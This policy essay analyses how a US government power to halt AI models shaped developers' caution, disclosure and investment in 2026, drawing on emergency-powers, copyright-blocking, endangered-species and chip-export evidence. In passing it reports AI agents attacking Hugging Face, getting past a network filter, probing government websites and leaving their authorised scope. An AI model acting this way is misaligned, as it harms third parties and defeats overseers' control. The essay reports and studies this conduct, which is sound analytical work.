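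The corresponding figure for ease of declaring is 1.4, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 2.7. The data are therefore consistent with no effect, and also with an effect as large as that of the extra powers. Another version of the estimate suggests that ease matters more in democracies. Bjørnskov and Voigt attribute this difference to the extra powers in their text, but the statistically significant term in their table is the one for ease. Ease was again not significant when they examined the 95 democracies separately.

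In their own estimates, governments were more likely to declare an emergency as infections rose, which doesn't support their conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. Officials seem to have responded both to the danger and to what they stood to gain. For AI, the second motive suggests we should look at what officials gain by ordering a halt. One such gain is commitments like those Anthropic made before the government lifted its June order.

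Bjørnskov and Voigt report in *State of Emergency* that half of the governments whose constitutions contain emergency provisions used them during the pandemic. The other half did not, even though the pandemic killed millions. Nine out of ten constitutions contain such provisions, whereas the AI cases lack a comparable count of governments that held a power, whether or not they used it. Some governments that did not use their emergency provisions used other powers instead. Argentina's president, for example, issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring an emergency. Among democracies whose constitutions offered few emergency powers, 79% of those with weak decree powers declared an emergency, compared with 41% of those with strong ones.

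The economists' other results also suggest that governments find substitutes. Countries without constitutional emergency provisions declare emergencies more often than countries with them, usually under ordinary statutes. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, identified 115 of 853 declarations (about 13%) as unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more common where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. A demanding procedure may stop some governments and lead others to ignore the law. The 13% covers only declared emergencies, so it doesn't show how often governments were tempted but held back.

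There are two reasons to be cautious about applying any of this to AI. Countries choose their constitutions, and a country with frequent earthquakes may have made emergencies easy to declare because of them. The political consequences also differ, since an emergency restricts everybody, including the government's supporters, whereas a halt can fall on one unpopular company. How easy a power is to use might therefore matter more for AI than for emergencies.

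### A filter built for another purpose

The cross-country data show that powers that are easier to use are sometimes used more, but not how anyone reasoned. We can see the reasoning in an English case from 2011. Six film companies asked the High Court to make BT, Britain's largest internet provider, block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. BT already had a suitable tool, a filter called Cleanfeed that it had voluntarily adopted in 2004 to block images of child abuse.

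The judge, Richard Arnold, granted the order on 28 July, about a month after the hearing. In a passage that McIntyre (2011) quotes in *Newzbin2*, Arnold counted the filter against BT, writing that the order merely required it to use a technical solution that it "already employs for a different purpose". BT accepted that this was feasible and did not argue that the cost was excessive. McIntyre thinks that without the filter, BT might also have been able to argue that such an order had no clear legal basis and that BT wouldn't know what it had to do.

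ISPreview's *Court Ruling Forces UK ISP BT to Block Piracy Websites* (2011) reports that Arnold's judgment described the cost to BT as "modest and proportionate". ISPreview's *Court Gives UK ISP BT 14 Days to Block the Newzbin2 Piracy* (2011) reports that BT later put the cost at about £5,000 to start and £100 for each later update, and that the court made BT pay. English courts have to ask whether such an order is proportionate, so the low cost of blocking was a legal argument for ordering it. A court could reason the same way about chips that need regular licences. If a government had installed them to prevent catastrophes, and a publisher then asked a judge to stop a model that had copied its books, the developer would find it hard to argue that compliance was impractical.

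In 2004 a BT director said the company would "simply cancel the project" if pressure to extend the filter became too great. By 2011 that wasn't realistic. A film-industry representative said the studios had chosen BT because it was the largest provider and already had the technology, which is unusually direct evidence that the filter's availability attracted use.

BT's existing Cleanfeed filter explains well why BT was the first provider ordered to block, but it is less clear that the filter determined whether any blocking happened. Copyright law already allowed such orders, and the courts soon extended them beyond BT. *High Court Orders Internet Service Providers to Block Access to File-Sharing Sites* (Prosser, 2013) describes an order that covered six providers with 94% of British internet users. We can't know whether Arnold would have refused the order if BT had needed to build a filter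 from nothing.

Use of the tool also stopped growing. TorrentFreak's *UK Pirate Site Blocking Requests Have Stopped, For Now* reports that the film and music industries stopped asking for new blocks after British providers had blocked well over a hundred sites. By the time of the article, two or three years had passed without a request against a traditional pirate site, although the old blocks remained and new pirate sites could flourish. Neither industry gave a concrete reason. TorrentFreak suggests that expense was part of the reason. The filter had made blocking cheap for BT, but the studios still had to pay to go to court, where an unopposed application cost an estimated £14,000 per site, plus £3,600 a year to maintain the block.

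## Does an unused power make AI developers more careful?

A developer that knows the government could take its model offline may test the model for longer, or sell it to fewer people at first. Counting halts misses this effect on companies that officials never stop. If the effect is large, it is one of the best arguments for readiness, because the public gets the extra care without a halt.

### When care is worth its cost

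Suppose a halt would cost a developer $200 million in lost sales and customers, while extra testing and better safeguards would cost $5 million. The chance that officials halt its model is 10% if the developer skips these measures and 2% if it takes them. Spending the $5 million therefore cuts its expected loss from a halt by $16 million, from $20 million to $4 million. The developer will take care, and officials will rarely use their power.

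Being careful saves a developer money if it costs less than the resulting reduction in the chance of a halt multiplied by the loss from a halt. Here, care has to lower that chance by more than 2.5 percentage points. If officials halt models to punish critics, or act on whichever alarming report reaches them first, the developer may face a 10% chance of a halt whether or not it is careful, so care saves it nothing.

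| How officials choose whom to halt | Chance of a halt if careless | Chance of a halt if careful | Saving from care | Is care worth $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly for carelessness | 10% | 2% | $16 million | Yes |
| Mostly at random | 10% | 8% | $4 million | No |
| Entirely arbitrarily | 10% | 10% | Nothing | No |

Developers take the most care under the officials in the first row, who also halt the fewest models. A harsher penalty can make up for some randomness in the officials' decisions. If a halt cost the developer $300 million, care would save $6 million in the second row, which is more than it costs. In the third row, no penalty is harsh enough to make care worthwhile.

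Developers act on what they expect officials to do. Before June 2026, a developer might reasonably have put the chance of a halt near zero, since no American statute clearly covered one. The order against Fable 5 must have raised that estimate. But a rival would have struggled to see what precaution could have prevented the order, because government testers had tried the model before launch and, by Anthropic's account, weaker models could find the same flaws.

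A developer can also protect itself by doing whatever officials ask. Suppose they ask it to limit its first customers, which costs $8 million in delayed sales and cuts the chance of a halt to 1%. Including the remaining risk, complying costs $10 million. Under the officials in the first row, testing costs $9 million, also including the remaining risk, so the developer tests. Under arbitrary officials, testing costs $25 million and doing nothing costs $20 million, while complying still costs $10 million. The developer therefore complies and skips the testing, since testing could now save it at most $2 million. An arbitrary power can thus make a developer follow requests without making it more careful, unless officials also ask for good testing.

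### Governing by threat

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite gave the classic account of rarely used sanctions in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They describe a regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, warnings and fines higher up, and the loss of a company's licence at the top. A regulator with a severe enough penalty at the top can do nearly all its work by persuasion, because companies know that refusing to comply can lead to it. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that the severe penalty is not credible on its own, since nobody believes that a regulator will close a company over a small fault. They also want public-interest groups to take part in the negotiations, so that the regulator and the industry can't settle matters privately.

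The American law professor Tim Wu defends agencies' use of threats as a substitute for law in *Agency Threats* (2011). He thinks threats are most useful when a technology or business model is new and the facts are unclear, and much harder to justify in a settled industry. Brito (2014) objects that agencies often turn to informal pronouncements to avoid the reviews that slow down formal rules, and that the threats Wu defends need not be enforceable.

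Frontier AI fits Wu's conditions about as well as any industry could. But officials are least able to tell careful developers from careless ones when the facts are unclear, so they treat the two more alike and developers have less reason to take care. On Wu's argument, a threat may therefore be easiest to justify where it does least to improve safety.

### The order that disclaimed licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. He had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry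 officials wanted 14 days, and Trump settled on 30.

Under the order, the National Security Agency's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Participating developers could ask whether their models were covered, give the government early access, and help officials choose the trusted partners who would receive the models before everyone else. Under section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

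That assurance applies only to the section that contains it, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold by law. Ten days later, Commerce used one of those powers, an export-control law, against Anthropic. Trump had not promised to leave older powers unused, so the two actions contradict each other only in spirit, though the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls them a stark contradiction.

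In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray noted early on that the order was formally voluntary but set up a substantial system, including classified benchmarks and a government-managed review period. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, wrote that people still feared the voluntary system would later become mandatory.

### OpenAI's limited release

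The first major test came in late June, when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to let only a few partners that the government had approved use GPT-5.6 at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The framework was not due until August, so officials were not applying its rules.

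Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model on Wednesday 24 June with Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary who had signed the letter to Anthropic. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. A source told Axios that officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that the administration was not suddenly becoming stricter.

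OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company wrote that it had limited the launch at the government's request and shared the participants' names with officials. Altman described stronger control to his staff, saying the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a memo reported by The Information and summarised in Tech Brew's *OpenAI's government chaperone*. About 20 organisations got access. Steptoe notes that the list was not public and that nobody could apply to join it.

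OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability within weeks.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran further tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions on the spot, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. On 7 July Axios reported that Commerce had approved a broad launch, though Reuters could not immediately verify this. OpenAI released all three versions of the model on 9 July, after a 13-day preview. Fable 5 had been offline for 19 days, but Anthropic had to withdraw a model that people were already using, while OpenAI only had to delay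 access for new customers.

### Could OpenAI have refused?

No official ordered OpenAI to do anything, so in the legal sense it acted voluntarily. But it probably could not have refused without ending up worse off than if nobody had asked, which is a more useful test. Officials made the request within two weeks of the Fable order, they believed that GPT-5.6 had similar abilities, and Lutnick could have sent OpenAI the same kind of letter.

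Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later frontier model, and calls the government's scheme "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, similarly describes the 2 June order as an involuntary approval system. The two pieces reach similar conclusions across party lines, but neither has inside evidence of why OpenAI agreed.

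Some evidence suggests the Fable order was not the reason. A source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before that order. On 5 May 2026, Axios reported new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements earlier. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI had already agreed to reviews and that the White House would have stepped in even without the 2 June order (*White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*).

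But letting officials test a model is different from agreeing to withhold it from customers. The earlier cooperation explains how officials already knew what GPT-5.6 could do. It doesn't explain why OpenAI gave up its planned open launch, a decision Altman announced on X as "bad news". OpenAI said that complying was the strongest path to wide release, which makes sense only if it thought refusing would bring a longer or less certain delay.

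OpenAI may not have learned that from Anthropic's experience. Soon after Trump signed the June order, and before the action against Fable, Mowshowitz had already wished companies "good luck dealing with the consequences if you tell the President no." The Fable order made an existing threat more credible and showed which legal tool officials would use. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the day GPT-5.6 became generally available, suggests that Congress examine how the restriction on Anthropic affects other companies' compliance.

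### Obedience and care

The government's request delayed a release, but whether it made OpenAI more careful is harder to establish. Before the preview, the company had already put more than 700,000 hours of chip time into automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It also said it was releasing the model in phases because benchmarks can't capture every way people might misuse a model. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's message, since a company that wanted a phased release for its own reasons would not have planned an open one. The public accounts do not mention any change to the model that resulted from the government's extra tests.

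OpenAI also had little guidance on what it needed to do. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay complains that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, called the system "almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS. Both developers asked for something more predictable. OpenAI wanted a repeatable process for future releases, and Anthropic wanted an industry framework for judging how serious a jailbreak is, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Companies in the example's position would want the same, because they can't lower the chance of a halt without knowing what raises it.

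The finished framework has not helped much. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would see the details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even those companies could not scan or photograph the document when officials presented it at a meeting, so they were working largely from memory. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in mid-October that the government still had not published it. Developers outside the meetings know least about what being careful would achieve. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). That gives companies a reason to please officials, and only incidentally a reason to be careful.

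The threat also covered only part of what developers do. Mowshowitz agrees with another commentator, Andrew Curran, that reviews like this slow the release of models but not their training, so companies' internal models will move further ahead of what the public can use. From 11 to 13 July, just after GPT-5.6 reached the public, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes the attack to its agents. The government had just spent weeks checking whether outsiders could misuse an OpenAI model, but this attack came from a test inside the company. One incident doesn't show that OpenAI had become less careful, but it does show that a credible threat to a company's releases doesn't necessarily make its internal testing safe.

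### Caution that nobody ordered

Developers have also changed their behaviour for reasons mostly unrelated to any halt. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules that link a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The US government had not yet taken any AI model offline.

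Supporters of readiness can say that this is what happens when a developer has no halt to fear and a rival close behind. The example is consistent with this, since the threat of a halt gives a developer no reason to spend anything on care if there is no chance of one. But in February the Pentagon was also threatening Anthropic to make it loosen its limits on military use. A power over developers can make them less careful or more careful, depending on what the officials who hold it want.

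The largest voluntary restraint came from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company paused some of its training for two weeks, and OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused training and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed that pause to an agent that had got past a network filter during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

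In each case the company was reacting to something its own systems had done. The government's power was the same in early July as in August, so that power alone can't explain why OpenAI paused when it did. But an incident raises the chance that the government will order a halt. A company whose agents have been probing government websites has good reason to expect officials to contact it, and might pause before they tell it to.

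The content of the pauses is more informative than their timing. Officials had asked OpenAI to limit a release, and the framework covers models nearing release. OpenAI stopped training, which went well beyond any known request from officials. A company that feared only a halt would more likely have submitted its next model for review and kept training. This suggests that the company's own worries, or its exposure to lawsuits and bad publicity, were at least part of the reason.

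Recent disclosures also suggest that a halt is not what developers fear most. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in early August Meta became the third major developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. Such a disclosure gives officials a reason to stop the model, so a developer that feared a halt above all would keep quiet if it could. However, the companies whose systems were breached might disclose it themselves.

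### An accord without penalties

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) to internal controls on their models, a team that checks the controls, an external auditor and board oversight. Trump called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm thought the White House appeared to have turned towards light regulation. The companies signed voluntarily, and no law penalises them for breaking their promises.

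In December the companies and the administration agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A board committee should also aim to meet by the end of January to review compliance.

The companies' signatures on the accord are weak evidence of care. The companies may have accepted persuasion because officials had shown in June what else they could do, which is how Ayres and Braithwaite intended the pyramid to work. But signing required little of them, and they may have preferred a promise they could interpret themselves to a law that others would interpret. Whether they hire auditors who can embarrass them, and give those auditors real access, will be better evidence.

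Congress could make the unspoken threat explicit. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would require developers to give the National Security Agency 30 days to evaluate a covered model, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk reports that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. They would then at least have a list of things to fix, which the private approvals in June did not provide.

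### Telling the motives apart

The effect of fearing a halt is hard to isolate because developers often have other reasons to take the same precautions. Suppose the careless developer in the example has a 3% chance of causing an accident that would cost it $300 million in damages and lost business, and that care cuts this chance to 1%. Care then saves an expected $6 million in accident losses, which exceeds its $5 million cost, so the developer would be careful even if the government had no power to stop it. An observer who saw a powerful government and a careful developer might wrongly conclude that the power caused the care.

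These motives predict different patterns of care, though. If developers mainly fear a halt, they would concentrate on the risks officials measure. The government's benchmark under the June order measures only hacking abilities, so a developer's spending on cyber safeguards should have grown faster after June than its spending on safeguards against biological weapons. If developers fear lawsuits, they would take most care where an identifiable victim could sue, and would adjust it in response to court judgments and insurance premiums. If they fear for their reputation, they would take more care after any well-publicised accident, including a competitor's. If their staff are worried about the danger itself, they would also take care with internal models that customers, officials and journalists never see.

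Comparing the months before and after 12 June would not show whether the power made developers more careful, even with good records, because models also became more capable over the summer and gave everyone more to worry about. A court ruling that took the power away would be more useful. If Commerce could no longer stop a model by letter, and developers tested less at the next release while their legal exposure and the public mood stayed the same, fear of a halt would be the likely reason they had tested more before. Commerce withdrew the Fable order before the courts could provide that test. If the Gottheimer bill passes, researchers could compare models just inside its definition with models just outside it, unless developers arrange to fall outside it.

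Two simpler records would also help. One is a list of every request officials have made to a developer, with the developer's answer and what happened next. If some companies had refused without consequence, OpenAI's agreement in June would look much more voluntary. The other is a dated account of testing hours, delayed releases and near misses, kept in the same form by every developer. The government could have asked for some of this in its framework, but sources told Axios in September that the final version has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents their models cause before release.

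## Can an unused power make AI developers harder to oversee?

A developer that fears a halt can lower the risk of one without making its model safer. It can rush to finish before officials are ready, keep its model just below the size that attracts their attention, tell them less, or put its work where they can't reach it. It can also decide that the work is no longer profitable. These are all anticipatory effects, and most would leave officials with less knowledge or control than before. The evidence is uneven: within the AI industry it comes mostly from the chip trade, and some of the best comes from outside the industry, from pine forests in North Carolina.

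### Hurrying

Chinese companies have repeatedly bought American and allied chip technology in bulk before Washington could restrict it. Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and several startups had been stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, which makes up about half the production cost of an AI chip, since early 2024 because they expected US curbs (Dawn, *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*, 2024). The curbs came that December. In the month before they took effect, Huawei and others reportedly stockpiled seven million Samsung chips, probably worth more than $1 billion, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*.

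In early 2025, Chinese companies were stockpiling the H20, a processor that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reports that the three companies asked for about a million of them, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. The orders exceeded $12 billion, and several billion dollars' worth arrived before the US imposed a licence requirement in April. The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips*, citing The Information, puts Chinese orders in the first quarter higher, at $16 billion or more. Nvidia's Chinese sales for the whole of the previous financial year were just over $17 billion.

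Fear of the curbs was not the only reason for the stockpiling. The startup DeepSeek had just made AI popular in China, and Tencent began adding its model to WeChat in February, so demand would have jumped anyway. The memory purchases of 2024 are better evidence of that fear because they came before the boom. Whatever the reason for them, the stockpiles reduced the effect of the curbs. An executive at a supplier told Nikkei Asia, which first published KrASIA's article, that the Chinese clients were calm and still planned to build more data centres that year.

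Any test with a control group has to come from outside AI. The US Endangered Species Act forbids people to damage the habitat where a protected animal lives, so a landowner may cut suitable trees freely only until the animals move in. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and protecting one colony could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in timber. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990. They estimate that an owner with no colony within 15 miles had a 44.1% chance of cutting a 50-year-old stand in that period, compared with 50.9% for an owner with 171 colonies nearby.

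The extra cutting took at most about 1.6% of the region's mature private pine. But in the Sandhills, where most of the birds lived, the lost timber could have supported 21 to 67 colonies, when private land there held only 84 colonies. The Act also stopped owners who already had woodpeckers from cutting, and Lueck and Michael can't tell which effect was larger.

Other research on the Act is mixed. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) estimates that landowners who feared habitat rules developed their land about a year sooner. *The Cost of Species Protection* (Frank, Auffhammer and colleagues, 2025), a national study, concludes that the Act's effects on land markets are probably minor, and explains that earlier case studies looked at places where protection mattered most. So the woodpecker study shows that the Act can make landowners hurry to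 develop, but not that it usually does.

The Act had been in force for years, so the timber owners were hurrying to cut their trees before the birds arrived, rather than before a new law took effect. A power to stop AI could similarly encourage developers to act early if it applied only after somebody had found a dangerous ability, because developers decide when to test and when to release. The closest equivalent to felling the trees is publishing a model's weights before anybody has tested it.

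Chip buyers had a different advantage, months of warning. A government that could act in a day would give them none, so in this respect being ready leaves less chance to rush. The danger comes while a government is visibly building a power it can't use yet. Lueck and Michael mention that when North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners developed 15 to 20 times a normal year's area within a few months.

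### Staying just under the line

Bills introduced in 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause work on systems whose training takes more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process is running, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, so a developer planning a training run slightly above the threshold would have a reason to keep it just below. Officials would then have no duty to review a model that was almost as capable.

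No developer is known to have sized a training run this way, but chip designers openly do the equivalent. After the US restricted Nvidia's H100 in 2022, the company introduced the weaker H800 for China. When the rules tightened, it introduced the H20, which KrASIA reports has about a tenth of the H100's computing power for training.

This was partly what the rules were for, since Washington wanted Chinese buyers to have weaker chips. A limit fails only if something dangerous falls below it. The H20 sold well because it runs trained models fairly well. Chinese AI developers also bought the RTX 5090D V2, which Nvidia designed for gamers and animators and to comply with the rules, according to *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*, a summary of Financial Times reporting by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. A compute limit on training is more likely to let something dangerous through because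 it goes out of date so quickly.

Companies sometimes do the opposite and stay well within a legal limit. Since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres have needed a US licence to provide Chinese companies with computing power above a certain threshold. Distributors of Nvidia's chips have reportedly told customers that they won't sell to anyone who rents Chinese businesses any computing power (Korea JoongAng Daily, *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*). They presumably think the sales aren't worth the risk of a mistake. Such caution would be much more expensive for a developer whose whole business depends on the size of its models.

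Lawmakers can also set a threshold that is harder for developers to stay just below. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the same two sponsors, Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban "superintelligence", which it defines by what a system can do or could easily be modified to do, not by compute. A system would qualify if it matched human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Developers can't stop just short of that threshold because nobody knows exactly where it is, but the same vagueness could let an official with a grudge decide that a model she disliked had crossed it. S. 2938, another Senate bill, takes a middle course. According to Congress Docket, a bill tracker, it sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and lets the Energy Secretary propose a different definition, which Congress would have to approve. That would keep the threshold public, though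 Congress may take longer to change it than developers take to get round it.

### Telling officials less

Suppose a developer discovers during private testing that its model can do something alarming. If it tells the government, it faces a 30% chance of a halt that would cost it $200 million, an expected loss of $60 million. If it says nothing, there is a 20% chance that the secret comes out and officials halt the model anyway, an expected loss of $40 million. The developer says nothing because its expected loss is lower that way.

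A fine for concealment would have to exceed $100 million to change that decision. Better detection would also change it if, for example, independent testers raised the chance of discovery to 35%, because the expected loss from staying silent would then be $70 million. A promise that developers who report a fault may fix it first would work too. If that cut the chance of a halt to 10%, the expected loss from reporting would fall to $20 million.

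Developers may have an incentive to stay silent even when officials are fair. In the example, officials may be right to halt 30% of the models that developers report, but any government that acts on what developers tell it gives them some reason to disclose less.

Politicians have already used AI developers' admissions to argue for stopping them. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office released on 3 September to announce the bill, cited breaches of other companies' systems that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. It also quoted the companies' past promises to stop if their models became unsafe, and presented the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. A senator should be free to use public facts this way, but a company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to publish fewer promises and describe its accidents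 more vaguely.

People outside the companies who warn of dangers have faced something similar. Mowshowitz wrote that when the White House limited access to GPT-5.6, opponents of regulation blamed the people who had warned about such models and had asked for laws. He compared this to blaming the people who warned about COVID-19 in January 2020 for the badly planned lockdowns of March. He thought the officials were reacting clumsily to a real problem that would have existed even without the warnings.

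Successful concealment leaves no record, so it is hard to say how common it is. American landowners call getting rid of a protected animal before officials find it "shoot, shovel, and shut up". Lueck and Michael knew of two Florida cases in which prosecutors charged people with killing woodpeckers, and thought it quite possible that others had escaped arrest. In AI, the June order did not stop companies from disclosing the breaches that Sanders used, but those breaches had victims who could have spoken first. A worrying result from an internal test has no outside victim to report it, though it is the sort of information officials most need before a release.

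The June order gives developers less reason to hide known faults than one might expect, because Amazon raised the alarm and Anthropic could not have prevented that by saying nothing. But outside researchers now know that reporting a jailbreak can lead to defenders losing access to a model they use. Some will hesitate to report one, and a researcher who works for a competitor may be too willing to.

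This complicates the position of Winter and Bullock, who want governments to collect information and avoid new coercive powers. Developers would be most open with an office that could not stop them, but that office would belong to a government that can, as Commerce showed in June. The office can promise not to use a report against the company that submitted it, but the promise gives the company little protection if another department can read the report.

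### Moving out of reach

On 31 July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American experts, who supposedly said Nvidia had mature technology for locating its chips and disabling them remotely. The regulator also cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features on exported chips. Two members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, which would require mechanisms to detect smuggling or misuse, but it had not advanced. China Daily (2025), carrying the state news agency's account, adds that the regulator demanded supporting documents.

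Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* then argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers and would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". It cited the serious flaws that researchers found in the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip designed to give the US government access. It also compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

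Nvidia was defending a large market, but its point about trust doesn't depend on its motives. Nvidia said no shutdown feature existed, and Congress had not passed even the milder tracking bill, yet the proposal alone gave Beijing a reason, or a pretext, to question American chips. The Pause Button and Buterin's weekly signatures would both need hardware much like what the regulator described. Buterin's version answers part of the objection because no country could use it against another, but it would still tempt hackers.

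Beijing did later steer buyers away from Nvidia. In January 2026 it limited purchases of the H200 to "necessary" and "special" cases, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). The H200 was a more powerful chip that Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia sell, and Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about two million of them, worth more than $54 billion. In May China banned the RTX 5090D V2, and Trump said China had chosen not to approve the H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to have 86% of the country's AI chip market by 2030, according to Antena 3.

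Fear of a remote shutdown can explain at most part of this. Observers quoted by BGR also suggested industrial policy and bargaining over trade as motives. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that China's effort to stop depending on foreign chip-making equipment began long before the US expanded its controls. A kill switch might speed up a departure already under way.

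Chinese AI developers have also found ways to use American chips without importing them legally. They could legally rent time in a foreign data centre, because the controls restricted where a chip went but not who used it. A White House adviser said that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another 22%.

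The November licence rule shows that a government can still restrict developers who move, at least while it controls something they need. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for data-centre space in Indonesia. Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its next model in November, but the release may now slip to 2027 or later, partly because of the rule. In the long term, the rule could instead weaken the government's control. Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan, and American licences won't reach Chinese developers that switch to it.

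American developers would find it harder to escape a halt. Their staff, investors and data centres are mostly in the United States, and a company that sells access to its model would lose most of its income by publishing the weights. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have considered publishing weights to escape a halt. Their customers could more easily switch to Chinese models. The commentator Andrew Curran, whom Mowshowitz quotes, put those models about nine months behind and feared that staggered American releases would let them close the gap. Mowshowitz replied that a two-month delay to each release would cut the lead to seven months and leave it there, because training would continue at the same pace. He expects open models to match Mythos's hacking ability within about a year. He thinks Washington could then stop most Americans from using them, but not a determined person who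 runs one at home or rents a server in China.

The June order demonstrated the risk directly to customers abroad, who lost Fable 5 within hours, in allied and hostile countries alike, over a fault that had nothing to do with them. One of Mowshowitz's readers commented that if only Americans could use the best models, Europe and Taiwan would have "very different incentives", as would the roughly half of leading AI researchers who aren't American. The comment is a guess about motives and doesn't report anything a government did. Hoefer mentions a group of cybersecurity experts who wrote to Washington asking it to reverse the order, which shows that they objected but not that customers stopped using American models. Cancelled contracts or new public spending on domestic models would be better evidence, but still hard to interpret, because many governments were already paying for domestic models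 before June, and Fable came back after eighteen days.

### Investing less

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to build and would earn $1.1 billion if nobody stopped it. If a halt would eliminate all of that income, the project stops being worthwhile once the chance of a halt exceeds about 9%. For a model that would earn $1.3 billion, the threshold is about 23%. A power to stop AI therefore discourages the least profitable projects first, and these may include most attempts by newcomers to catch up.

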